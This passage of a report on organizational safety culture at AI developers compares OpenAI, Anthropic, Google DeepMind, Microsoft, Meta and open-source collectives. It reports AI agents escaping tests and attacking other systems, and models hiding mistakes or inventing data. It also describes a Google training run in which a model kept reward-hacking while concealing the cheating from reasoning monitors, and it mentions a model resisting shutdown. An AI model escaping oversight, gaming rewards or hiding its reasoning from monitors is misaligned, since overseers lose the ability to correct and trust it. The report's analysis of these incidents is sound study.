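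OpenAI published the rules on September 16 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six further cases. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, OpenAI will publish incidents that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those that need a closer look within twelve. Complicated cases, especially those that involve other organizations, follow a slower track, and legal or security concerns can delay the release of details. The company may publish a preliminary notice before it finishes investigating.

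Six business days is at least eight calendar days, and twelve is at least sixteen. These deadlines are a real commitment for a company that had none before, and outsiders will be able to notice some breaches. Much depends on who decides that an incident is ready, and when. An attack on another company is likely to count as complicated, so the incidents the public most needs to hear about could end up on the slower track.

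OpenAI says there is no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the company has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets reporting deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadlines run from the moment a company becomes aware of the problem, which leaves less room to dispute when they start. But the reports go to regulators, not the public, and a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fall into any of the categories. Europe's AI Act leaves a larger gap. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the Act's reporting duties begin when a company places a model on the market,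 and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never for sale.

Disclosure deadlines would have done little to prevent the attack. Once OpenAI's staff understood in July what had happened, the company told the public within about a day. The delay came earlier, in getting word from the team that saw the message board in May to the people who could have acted on it. A publishing deadline can help indirectly, because someone has to collect incidents internally before the company can publish them. If someone had been doing that in May, the leaders handling the outage in July might have known about the sighting.

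### Structure, pressure or leadership

Organizational structure is a good explanation for why the sighting was not passed on. One team knew about the message board, another group handled the outage, and nothing obliged the first to tell the second. On-call staff had also learned of the board a week before the outage. One would expect this from a company that had kept the habits of a small laboratory, where people hear about everything in conversation, after it had grown too large for that to work. The gap in monitoring looks similar, since OpenAI had a good tool but no one made sure that every team used it.

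Production pressure explains the executives' answer to the emails better than structure does, because they gave the release date as their reason. Structure is a poor explanation because the emails went directly to the executives, as an organic firm is supposed to make easy, and the executives understood them well enough to reply. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, combines the two explanations. 凤凰网, a Chinese news site, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's security is roughly what one would expect from a laboratory that has expanded at an astonishing speed for four years and cares more about beating its rivals than about protecting its own systems. His description fits, although he is an outsider and his company sells security.

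Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved. Critics had questioned the company's leaders long before these accounts. Fortune (2025) describes *The OpenAI Files*, in which two nonprofit watchdogs collected documents and insiders' accounts that raised concerns about the leaders' integrity and the company's culture. Because the watchdogs set out to collect concerns, their collection is better evidence that the concerns existed than that they were typical.

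French-Owen, by contrast, says that executives, including Brockman and Altman, were highly visible and often joined discussions on Slack. Both accounts may be true. An executive can join dozens of conversations a day and still not hear about an important one, and employees who see their leaders so often may assume they already know about it.

Leaders at AI developers also have less freedom than their titles suggest. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the best researchers have great leverage over their employers because they are so scarce. After some of them criticized a pro-AI political group, Brockman dropped a plan to give it another $25 million. Employees also say they helped to turn OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. This fits Burns and Stalker's account of the organic firm, where prestige goes to expertise that outsiders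 also value. Yet while researchers could change the company's politics, two employees could not get a test monitored. One likely reason is that many researchers can join a public argument, whereas employees who send an email about a test are on their own.

Leadership and pressure are hard to separate because leaders decide how much of the pressure to pass on. OpenAI's executives could have delayed the release, as they did with later ones after the attack, when rivals were no less threatening. Comparing OpenAI with other companies helps a little to separate the two. 凤凰网 reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems without the company's knowledge. These companies have different leaders and very different structures, but they are in the same race and work with the same technology, which keeps surprising them. Researchers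 interviewed for NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) said that the leading companies in general were too focused on racing. The character of OpenAI's executives is therefore unlikely to have been the main cause, although it may have made matters worse. Yang reports that OpenAI has had the most incidents and, in the view of experts, some of the most serious. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and a critic of the company, blames poor security and sloppy training, but adds that other companies are not much better.

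Based on the public evidence, production pressure best explains why executives set the warning aside, and the company's structure best explains why no one put the later warnings together. This judgment relies on a few emails seen by reporters and on the company's own chronology, and better records could overturn it.

The three explanations predict different things. If structure was the main cause, warnings should get lost between teams even when no launch is near, and gaps in monitoring should line up with the boundaries between teams. If pressure was, staff should have been more willing to let a test continue as a release date approached, and the tests that held up a release should have had the weakest oversight. If leadership was, executives who faced similar deadlines should have responded differently to similar warnings. An investigator could check much of this against dated copies of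 the emails, the on-call log for June 27 and a record of who decided which evaluations to monitor.

Investigators would also have to ask staff about their reasoning. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent inquiries into the root causes of such incidents, with staff interviews and access to the models and their training data. METR mainly wants to know why the models misbehaved, but the same interviews could show why a person on call in June thought it was safe to carry on, and whether that person believed they were allowed to stop.

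### Anthropic's more formal arrangements

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and from early on it put more of its safety governance in writing. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

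Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and a special class of shares lets them elect some of the directors, eventually a majority. The aim is to have directors whom investors did not choose. However, Anthropic also lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

Formal governance was not enough to spare Anthropic trouble of the kind that OpenAI had. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its models during tests and, like OpenAI, it had not known about them as they happened. Its formal arrangements also did not prevent it from dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally that February. Under the policy's rules, the board approved such changes in consultation with the Trust, so Anthropic could remove a safeguard while following its formal process.

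The arrangements are useful, but mainly at the top of the company and for large decisions, such as whether to release a model. The intrusions happened during testing, where safety depends on whether somebody has closed off the network and is watching the agents. A trustee who helps to choose the board can do very little about that day to day. The officer is closer to the work but is not independent of it. Jared Kaplan, who took over the role in 2024, was also a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, so he had the same conflict of interest as the research leaders who oversee safety at OpenAI.

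OpenAI and Anthropic are also more alike than the comparison implies. OpenAI has its own advisory group, a written framework and a board committee that can halt a release, and both companies grew quickly from small groups of researchers. Anthropic's extra formality would need to have a large effect to show up in a comparison of two companies. Counting incidents does not help much, because a company that watches its agents more closely will find more incidents. OpenAI's six cases in September included models that hid mistakes or invented data, which another company might not have counted as incidents.

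Anthropic seems to have tolerated open dissent more than OpenAI did, at least in the autumn of 2026. According to Curi, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several current employees endorsed his concerns. A few weeks later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The cases differ, since OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and Coxon had already left. But employees who can publicly agree with a critic are probably less afraid to report an odd test result privately. Anthropic's written promises to protect people who raise concerns may have contributed to this tolerance, or the company may have made those promises because its founders already believed in tolerating dissent. Baron, Hannan and Burton's research is a reason to take the second explanation seriously.

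A fairer comparison would use three dates for each incident: when an employee first saw a sign of it, when someone with the authority to stop the work found out, and when the work stopped. At OpenAI, the first date was in late May and the last was July 19 or soon after. The second is uncertain because it is unclear whether the on-call staff in June had that authority. If Anthropic has better reporting lines than OpenAI, the gap between its first two dates should be shorter, even if its models misbehave just as often.

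## AI divisions of large technology companies

An AI division gets many of its rules from a parent company that wrote them for other products, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to write their own while they were growing. Google had lawyers, security engineers and launch reviews long before it had a chatbot, and a Google DeepMind researcher's work still has to go through them before it reaches the people who use Search or Chrome.

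Before the launch review, researchers in these divisions tend to work organically, forming small teams and switching projects when something looks promising. A division is therefore an organic unit inside a mostly mechanistic company. Lawrence and Lorsch found that such different units can work well together if someone coordinates them. In an AI division, much of this coordination happens at the launch review, which is rather late because the most serious incidents of 2026 began during testing.

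### What a large parent can pay for

The parent's most obvious contribution is staff, who can do far more safety work than a fifteen-person startup could. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company's experts handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. They also handled more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", such as systems that decide which patients get care first. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, ran more than 100 operations in 2025, and the company wrote response plans for 13 kinds of incident.

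Large companies are also audited, sometimes because a regulator requires it. In 2019 Facebook, as Meta was then called, agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American regulator. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* notes that the settlement requires independent audits every other year until 2039. Few startups have done enough harm for a regulator to require outside audits for that long.

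The main drawback of dividing the work among teams is that responsibility spreads out. One team trains a model, another adds filters and a third builds the product, so each can think of safety as somebody else's job. *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus, 2023) draws on interviews with 27 AI engineers, who often saw the questions in responsible AI guidelines as outside their power or responsibility. The engineers came from universities and open-source projects as well as companies, so the problem is not unique to large firms, though large firms have more teams to pass a problem between. Perrow valued modules because they keep faults from spreading, but a team that understands only its own module may not see what its work makes possible elsewhere.

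### Ethics staff who had to persuade

Most of these companies employed people to work on unfairness, privacy violations and other harms before they had formal rules for dangerous AI capabilities. In interviews with researchers, these employees repeatedly said that they could give advice but could rarely make decisions.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations about what helped or hindered responsible AI work. Companies mostly acted after outside pressure, such as bad press. Much of the work fell to people who did it on top of their ordinary jobs and got little credit for it in performance reviews. The practitioners wanted their employers to look for problems earlier and to reward people for finding them.

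In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd described how Silicon Valley companies absorbed ethics into their existing ways of thinking. People there assumed that clever engineers could work out the ethics themselves, that every problem needed a technical fix, and that ethical work had to make commercial sense. An employee who believed a product should not exist had trouble making that case in these terms, whereas a checklist was much easier to justify.

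*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 people and found a gap between companies' policies and what their staff did. Companies prioritized product launches, and harms were hard to express in the metrics they used to set goals. Ethics staff had no formal authority, so they had to rely on influence and personal charisma, and they took personal risks when they objected. Frequent reorganizations made this worse by breaking up the relationships they depended on. Reviewers with a written veto would keep that power after a reorganization, even if the executives they knew had moved.

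The problem also affected people without "ethics" in their job titles. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the proceedings of a 2024 workshop, includes an example from Melissa Valentine of Stanford. A group of data scientists who worked closely with users had little power in a larger team and had to compromise on methods they thought were important.

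These interviews show how good advice gets ignored, but they don't establish how often. Most of the people who agreed to talk had given the advice in question, and a product manager might have described some of the same disputes as reasonable decisions. The three interview studies also describe a period before large developers set up formal bodies to approve their most capable models, so reviewers may now have more authority.

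### Who reviews and who can block

The table compares Microsoft, Google and Meta. It uses Microsoft's report, Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), and the NPR investigation *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). It also uses the frameworks that Microsoft and Meta published in 2025 for their most capable models.

| | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta |
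|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Launch Review forum for models, and separate expert reviews for products | Product teams with trained "champions", and a central office for sensitive cases | An automated system for most product changes, and specialists for new or complex ones |
| Who can block a release? | The forum, which approves model releases | Senior executives, for the most capable models | A leadership team, for the most capable models |
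| To whom do reviewers report? | The forum is part of Google DeepMind; a council that includes Alphabet directors gives advice | A council led by the president and the chief technology officer; a board committee hears about progress | A chief compliance and privacy officer for products; a board committee oversees privacy |

At all three companies, the people who can block the most important releases also hold senior business roles. Reviewers have gained formal procedures since the interview studies, but in the hardest cases they still have to persuade an executive who may want the launch.

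### Google DeepMind and the accidental penalty

Google DeepMind described two safety councils in April 2025. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, checked research and projects against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommended measures against risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental tasks. Google's February 2026 report describes a newer AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members, which also makes recommendations. These councils include senior people, but the Launch Review forum has the power to approve a model.

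*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) disclosed a mistake in an earlier training run. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In this run, a penalty for cheating accidentally applied to the written reasoning. A model can reduce such a penalty by cheating less or by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning.

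The model mostly kept cheating but mentioned it less. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61% less common, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of its cheating that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention cheating less.

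If the 26% rise reflects the number of times the model cheated, there were 126 cases at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned cases rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone tracking only suspicious words would have thought the model was improving quickly.

People can respond to penalties in much the same way. At the National Academies workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding workers for having no accidents can discourage them from reporting accidents. A division that judged its teams by how few safety problems they reported would repeat Google's mistake with its own staff.

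Google deserves credit for publishing an error that makes one of the industry's main monitoring methods look fragile. OpenAI, by contrast, acknowledged its agents' activity on the German wiki only after outsiders had found it. But Google's error was also fairly easy to admit, because the run was small, was not part of any production model, and harmed nobody outside the company. Anyone assessing the division's safety culture would want to know who noticed the mistake, how long that took, and whether anyone then checked other runs for the same fault.

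Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm through scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) identified four ways harm might occur, searched for evidence against the company's claims, and developed three opposing arguments. In this case, better documentation made better outside scrutiny possible. However, an argument that a model lacks an ability does not apply to a later model that has it, so the company will need to keep making new arguments and opening them to criticism.

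### Microsoft's central office and its draft code

Microsoft has a central Office of Responsible AI, which gives guidance on sensitive uses, and champions throughout the company who help product groups apply its Responsible AI Standard day to day. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped develop the latest version of the Standard. This is a good sign by Adler and Borys's criteria, since rules tend to work better when the people who follow them helped write them.

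A champion works with the people building the product, so he or she can learn of a problem early but also shares their deadline. The central office is further from the work. The council above it is led by Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and has its own conflict of interest because Scott's job also includes AI.

This conflict was already visible shortly before ChatGPT's release. In March 2023, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in Platformer that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team. The team had once had about thirty people, but a reorganization in October 2022 had cut it to about seven. They reported that during the reorganization an executive told the team that Scott and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers. Microsoft replied that it still had its Office of Responsible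 AI and had been adding people to this work for six years. Both accounts can be true, because a company can employ more people on responsible AI overall while losing a team that knew how to challenge a particular product.

The company has since tried to put more of its safety rules into the models themselves. On September 14, 2026, it published a draft code of conduct for its in-house AI. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document intended to guide models from 2027. According to *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (Reuters, 2026), a model must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand. Breaking the code counts as a failure, even if the model completes its task. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, gave the public six weeks to comment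 and said the company would then use the code in training.

These are sensible aims, but training a model on a code does not guarantee that it will follow the code. In the accidental run at Google, the model became less open about cheating as its cheating increased. Microsoft will therefore have to test its models' behavior as well as their accounts of it. It will also still need rules for managers, because somebody has to decide whether a launch goes ahead if a model resists shutdown in one test out of fifty the night before.

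### Meta's automated reviews

Until 2025, Meta's human reviewers had to approve a new feature before it could reach billions of users. Allyn and Bond obtained internal documents that described a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team would complete a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" that listed the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm that it had met those requirements. People would still review some projects, including ones with new kinds of risk, but human review would no longer be the default, and the product team would decide whether to request it.

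The research firm eMarketer, citing an earlier report in The Information, wrote that privacy teams could also lose their authority over decisions to delay launches. That would matter more than the automation, because reviewers who find a problem but cannot delay the product have to rely on persuasion again, like the staff in the interview studies.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not judge them primarily on privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises. EPIC, an American privacy campaign group, argued that a proper assessment requires expertise in several subjects and an understanding of who will use the product.

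Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that people would still handle new and complex issues. Its privacy executive Rob Sherman told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that any problem the system flagged or did not cover would go to a person. He also confirmed that the first areas for automation included AI governance and youth protection, so "low-risk" described individual decisions rather than whole subjects. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* quotes the company as saying that it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy program, but that figure does not measure how many bad launches the program prevented.

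Critics underestimate the argument for automation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 changes carry a serious risk. Reviewers who must check all 1,000 are rushed and catch 70% of the dangerous ones, or 14. If the questionnaire selects only 100 changes for them to review, they have time to catch 95% of the dangerous ones among those. The new process is then safer if the 100 include at least 15 of the 20 dangerous changes. If they include only 10, reviewers will catch nine or ten, and users will be worse off than before.

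The safety of Meta's automated review depends on how well the system identifies the cases that need a person. It relies on answers from a team that wants to launch, and a questionnaire is most likely to miss unfamiliar risks. Audits could show how well the system works if Meta published how many dangerous changes it had approved. Microsoft also has employees answer a short set of questions to determine which requirements apply to them, and it checks the quality of the results. Assessing its process would require the same figure.

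*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) gives Meta's own favorable account of the change after a year. Michel Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes that AI now helps teams find and address problems faster and more accurately before launch. He is well placed to know, but he also introduced the system.

The reorganizations make the results harder to judge. According to Radical Compliance, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams in October 2025, and Protti told staff that automation meant "we don't need as many roles". The company apparently combined several of the remaining teams in a single compliance office managed from London. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Meta cut 600 jobs from Superintelligence Labs, its AI division, in the same week. According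 to TechRepublic's *Meta Lays Off 600 Employees in AI Division*, Alexandr Wang, who had joined as chief AI officer that June, announced those cuts. They affected Meta's long-standing research laboratory but spared the group with many of its newest senior recruits. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter about software engineering, that Meta laid off about 10% of its engineers the following May.

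None of this proves that safety suffered. Meta had hired rapidly in the early 2020s, and a better process may need fewer people, as Radical Compliance points out. But *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* found that safety staff lost knowledge and contacts they needed through repeated reorganizations. An AI division that changes its leaders and teams this often also loses some of the stability that people expect from a large company.

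### Steadier practice or better paperwork

Large companies clearly produce better paperwork, but the evidence that they also have steadier practices is mixed. Microsoft has reviewed sensitive uses of AI since 2019 and has handled more than 1,900 submissions, so at least one of its procedures has lasted through several generations of the technology. But a company can keep a procedure for years and still not follow it when it matters. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Both companies had the resources for a proper review and had already set up a process for one.

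The models are not very consistent either. Google DeepMind's released models ranged from fairly honest to among the worst in Gray Swan's cheating tests. Google and Meta have both disclosed that their models escaped from tests, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did. A large legal department seems to offer little protection against such escapes, since it works mostly on products and the escapes happened in research.

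Some of large companies' steadiness may come from regulation. According to Meta's internal announcement, its Irish headquarters would continue to make decisions about products and data in the European Union, which has stricter rules for online platforms. Meta had the same staff and technology everywhere but seems to have changed its reviews less where regulators might object. This fits what Bessen and colleagues found among startups that had dealt with privacy regulation before. If regulation is the cause, a small company under strict rules could be steadier than a large one without them.

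Large companies have enough records to test this more directly. They could check several years of reviews to see whether, in the last two weeks of a quarter, product teams ask for fewer human reviews or reviewers approve more launches. They could also list every unresolved safety problem on the day before a reorganization and count how many still had a named owner a month later.

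## Open-source collectives

In an open-source collective, a safety problem may never have anyone responsible for it, because nobody can assign work to a volunteer. Large companies can also leave a problem with nobody responsible when they reorganize. Collectives have still built large language models and their training datasets, coordinating the work with methods that programmers developed long before large AI models existed.

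### How volunteers coordinate

An open-source project usually keeps its files on a public site such as GitHub. Anyone can read them and propose a change, but only a maintainer can accept it. Automated tests check whether the change breaks anything, and other contributors comment on it in public. The project's license normally lets anyone copy the whole project and continue it separately, which programmers call forking.

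Forking is a little like resigning from a company and taking a full copy of the product. Because contributors can fork a project at any time, maintainers have a strong reason to listen to them. But a maintainer who rejects a dangerous change can't stop its author from publishing it in a fork.

Mature projects often have formal procedures for changing code but few for managing contributors. Developers of the Linux operating system must certify in writing that they have the right to submit each change. A public file lists who maintains each part, and long guides explain how to prepare a submission. But a contributor needs no interview or job title, and can stop contributing for a year without asking permission.

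Linux is hard to place on Burns and Stalker's scale. Its exact methods and hierarchy of maintainers are mechanistic, but people take up and drop roles as they like, which is organic. Measuring formalization separately, as the Aston group did, only partly solves the problem, since a single score would average strict rules for code with very loose ones for people. Open-source projects can also have formal rules for people. Debian, a project that packages Linux for users, has a written constitution and elects its leader every year.

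These methods suit writing software better than training a model. Hundreds of people can repair different parts of a program at once, but a large training run is one expensive job on one group of computers. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, some of them run by companies. Small, selected groups did most of the work before a model's release, and wide participation began afterwards. Most outsiders therefore arrive too late to argue against publishing the weights.

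### EleutherAI, BigScience and BigCode

EleutherAI's founders wanted to reproduce GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had kept private. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes the group two years later as a server on the chat service Discord that anyone could join. It had no formal membership, and nearly all discussion was public, so a stranger could read about a project's progress and start helping. Few AI developers have come closer to a purely organic structure. Burns and Stalker might have predicted its weaknesses. Volunteers lost interest and delivered work late or not at all. Members thought carefully about the risks of major releases, but they could not screen every conversation for information that might help someone do harm, so they relied on community norms.

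Many of EleutherAI's core members later left for jobs or founded companies. EleutherAI explained in a blog post that doing advanced research on top of a full-time job was "unsustainable for most contributors", and in early 2023 it became a nonprofit institute. It is now closer to a small research institute with a collective around it. According to its website, it has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. Its *Staff* page lists research teams and a head of policy and ethics.

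The collective's Discord server is still public and makes little distinction between staff and volunteers. But Linåker and colleagues report that the core team keeps the final say over its two most widely used software libraries, because a careless change could disrupt thousands of users. Elsewhere, volunteers organize their own projects. This division is sensible because it centralizes the decisions where mistakes would affect the most users.

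BigScience was much larger and always temporary. Hugging Face started it in 2021 with the French organizations behind a public supercomputer. According to *BLOOM* (2022), more than 1,200 people registered, though probably fewer participated actively. In *BigScience*, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) identify 308 participants with at least one traceable contribution.

The participants divided into 30 working groups, whose chairs met every two weeks. Before making a decision, a group was supposed to address every concern raised by people who had relevant expertise or would be affected by the decision. Members also wrote an ethical charter and adopted the final version by questionnaire. The questionnaire reached people who had no time for long debates but left less room for nuance. The license for BLOOM, the language model they built, restricted harmful uses.

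Although the project worked by consensus, Hugging Face had a great deal of power over it. Between 12 and 45 of the company's employees worked on the project full time, only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and the company's chief scientific officer had the final say. The project also faced production pressure. Akiki and colleagues write that it should have settled how to govern its data before looking for sources, but the supercomputer was available only for a limited time, so the groups had to do much of this work in parallel.

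BigScience released the language model BLOOM in 2022. BigScience's Hugging Face page still describes a one-year workshop, and people still post there about the model. If one of them found a serious fault, the working groups that built BLOOM would no longer be there to deal with it.

Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow founded BigCode in 2022 to build models that write code. It was more selective about participants, who needed a professional research background and had to follow a code of conduct, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023). By May 2023 it had 675 participants. They made technical decisions in working groups and task forces, and a steering committee led by the two companies settled disputes as a last resort. The card is a useful invention because outsiders can see from it who decides what. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack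 v2* (2024), which describes BigCode's next model and dataset, offers the card as an example for other projects.

BigCode also let programmers remove their code from The Stack, its training dataset. Forty-four people had done so by the time the project prepared the data for its StarCoder model, and by May 2023 the dataset had been downloaded 50,200 times. The terms of use required people who downloaded it to keep their copies up to date, but BigCode had no obvious way to check. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that someone else may have copied a programmer's code into another project, and that nobody knows how to remove specific information reliably from trained weights. *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"* describes a contributor to the NixOS operating system who objected to the dataset but lacked the authority to opt out on behalf of NixOS.

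A Hugging Face team released a third version of The Stack in July 2026, drawn from 224 million code repositories. Programmers can still opt out. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* warns that the full version may contain emails, passwords and other personal data, which users are responsible for removing, though a separate version for training has already had personal data removed. BigCode's dataset card describes a plan to update the dataset every three months, but according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, it had gone years without an update. Since removals take effect in new versions, a programmer who opted out during that gap presumably had to wait for the next one.

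### What model cards leave out

For many open models, the model card is the only safety document. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a card. The table shows how many of the cards included each section.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
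| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only about 7% of all the repositories (43% × 17.4%) had a card with a section on limitations. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, but even among the 100 most downloaded models, most cards had no such section.

These figures describe a website used by companies, students and hobbyists as well as collectives, so they can't show whether collectives do worse than companies. The researchers also detected sections by keyword, so they could have missed a card that discussed limitations under another heading.

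A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each, and downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with similar models. Testing a model for dangerous behavior takes much longer than writing a card. Software tools had generated about 85% of the environmental sections, which suggests that people will publish information when it takes no effort. But a tool can estimate electricity use far more easily than it can work out how someone might misuse a model.

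A more recent and much smaller study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), examined 100 cards. More than 90% described the model's design, evaluation measures and computing needs, but over 80% did not cover interpretability, or how the model arrives at its outputs. The two studies' samples differ too much to show whether documentation has improved since 2022, but the cards still covered technical details more often than information relevant to safety.

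Linåker and colleagues were surprised that safety rarely came up in their interviews, apart from copyright and data licensing. They had asked mainly about collaboration, so developers may not have had a reason to mention safety.

### Responsibility in a deepfake project

A developer who leaves out the limitations section may not have thought about misuse, or may consider it someone else's responsibility. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) reports a good deal of the second attitude among eleven interviewees from a project that makes software for deepfakes, videos in which one person's face replaces another's. The project publicly opposed non-consensual sexual deepfakes, and its leaders banned people who asked for help with them.

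Contributors gave several reasons for not doing more. The project's leaders had chosen a license that let anyone use the code for any purpose, but they spoke of this as a restriction on them. Some contributors thought other people would develop the technology anyway. Others compared the software to paint or Photoshop, arguing that nobody blames the makers of those products for an offensive picture.

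Leaders had considered a filter to block pornography, but anyone could have removed it from the code. One leader feared that users would then move to a fork without the project's ethical rules or moderators. This worry is reasonable, but a safeguard can be worth having even if experts can defeat it. Another participant pointed out that people who only wanted the finished video would struggle to remove a filter, and that it could stop all but very good programmers.

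The leaders' main sanction was to refuse technical support, and they did not always look for reasons to use it. One leader sometimes saw signs of pornographic use in crash reports but ignored them because the reports helped him improve the software. GitHub had more influence. It had put the project behind a login page, and the leaders adopted a code of conduct partly to get GitHub to lift that restriction.

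Eleven interviews in one project cannot represent open-source AI. The researchers chose this project because of its public stand on ethics, so contributors elsewhere may feel even less responsible.

### LAION-5B

LAION, a German nonprofit that grew out of an online community, published LAION-5B in March 2022. The dataset contained more than five billion links to images, with captions. The company Stability AI, which helped pay for the dataset, used it to train versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

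LAION had filtered the links for illegal content and described its filters as "rigorous" in a notice. Its leaders also knew that filters could miss things. 404 Media found that a researcher had been told on LAION's public Discord server that there was "no guarantee" all the illegal material was gone. Nobody outside LAION had a duty to follow up on the warning.

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) checked a dataset used to train AI image generators for child sexual abuse material. He did this work for the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse. He identified hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse, according to the Observatory's summary, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. By then, the dataset had been public for almost 21 months.

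| Who could act | What they could do | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| LAION | Withdraw the dataset and clean it | Withdrew it at once in December 2023 and released a cleaned version on August 30, 2024 |
| People with copies or datasets derived from it | Delete the links or the whole copy | Unknown; from August 2024 they could compare their data with the cleaned version |
| Runway, an AI company | Stop offering an old version of Stable Diffusion | Withdrew it on August 29, 2024 |
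| Sites that host image models | Stop offering models trained on the images | Each site decided for itself |

LAION could stop its own distribution immediately because it controlled the page. Cleaning the data took eight months, and LAION (2024) says it needed help from Stanford and from child-protection groups in Britain and Canada. The cleaning may have been slow, but the delay did little harm to new users because they could not get the dataset from LAION in the meantime.

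Fortune (2023) reported Thiel's call for sites to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion. However, ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the version Stanford had called the most popular for making explicit images remained easy to get until Runway withdrew it more than eight months later, so companies evidently do not always respond quickly.

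The Decoder reports that LAION removed 2,236 links, including 1,008 that Stanford had identified, from a dataset that now has 5.5 billion entries. That is about one link in 2.5 million, so a volunteer who checked 10,000 at random would have had about a 0.4% chance of finding one. Specialist groups could find them because they keep lists of known abuse images, which ordinary volunteers can't legally assemble. Outside inspection worked because an organization with the right expertise chose to examine the dataset.

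### The xz backdoor

The file-compression software xz is part of most Linux systems. For years its main maintainer was Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer who worked on it unpaid. AI developers run their models on Linux and depend on many small projects like this one.

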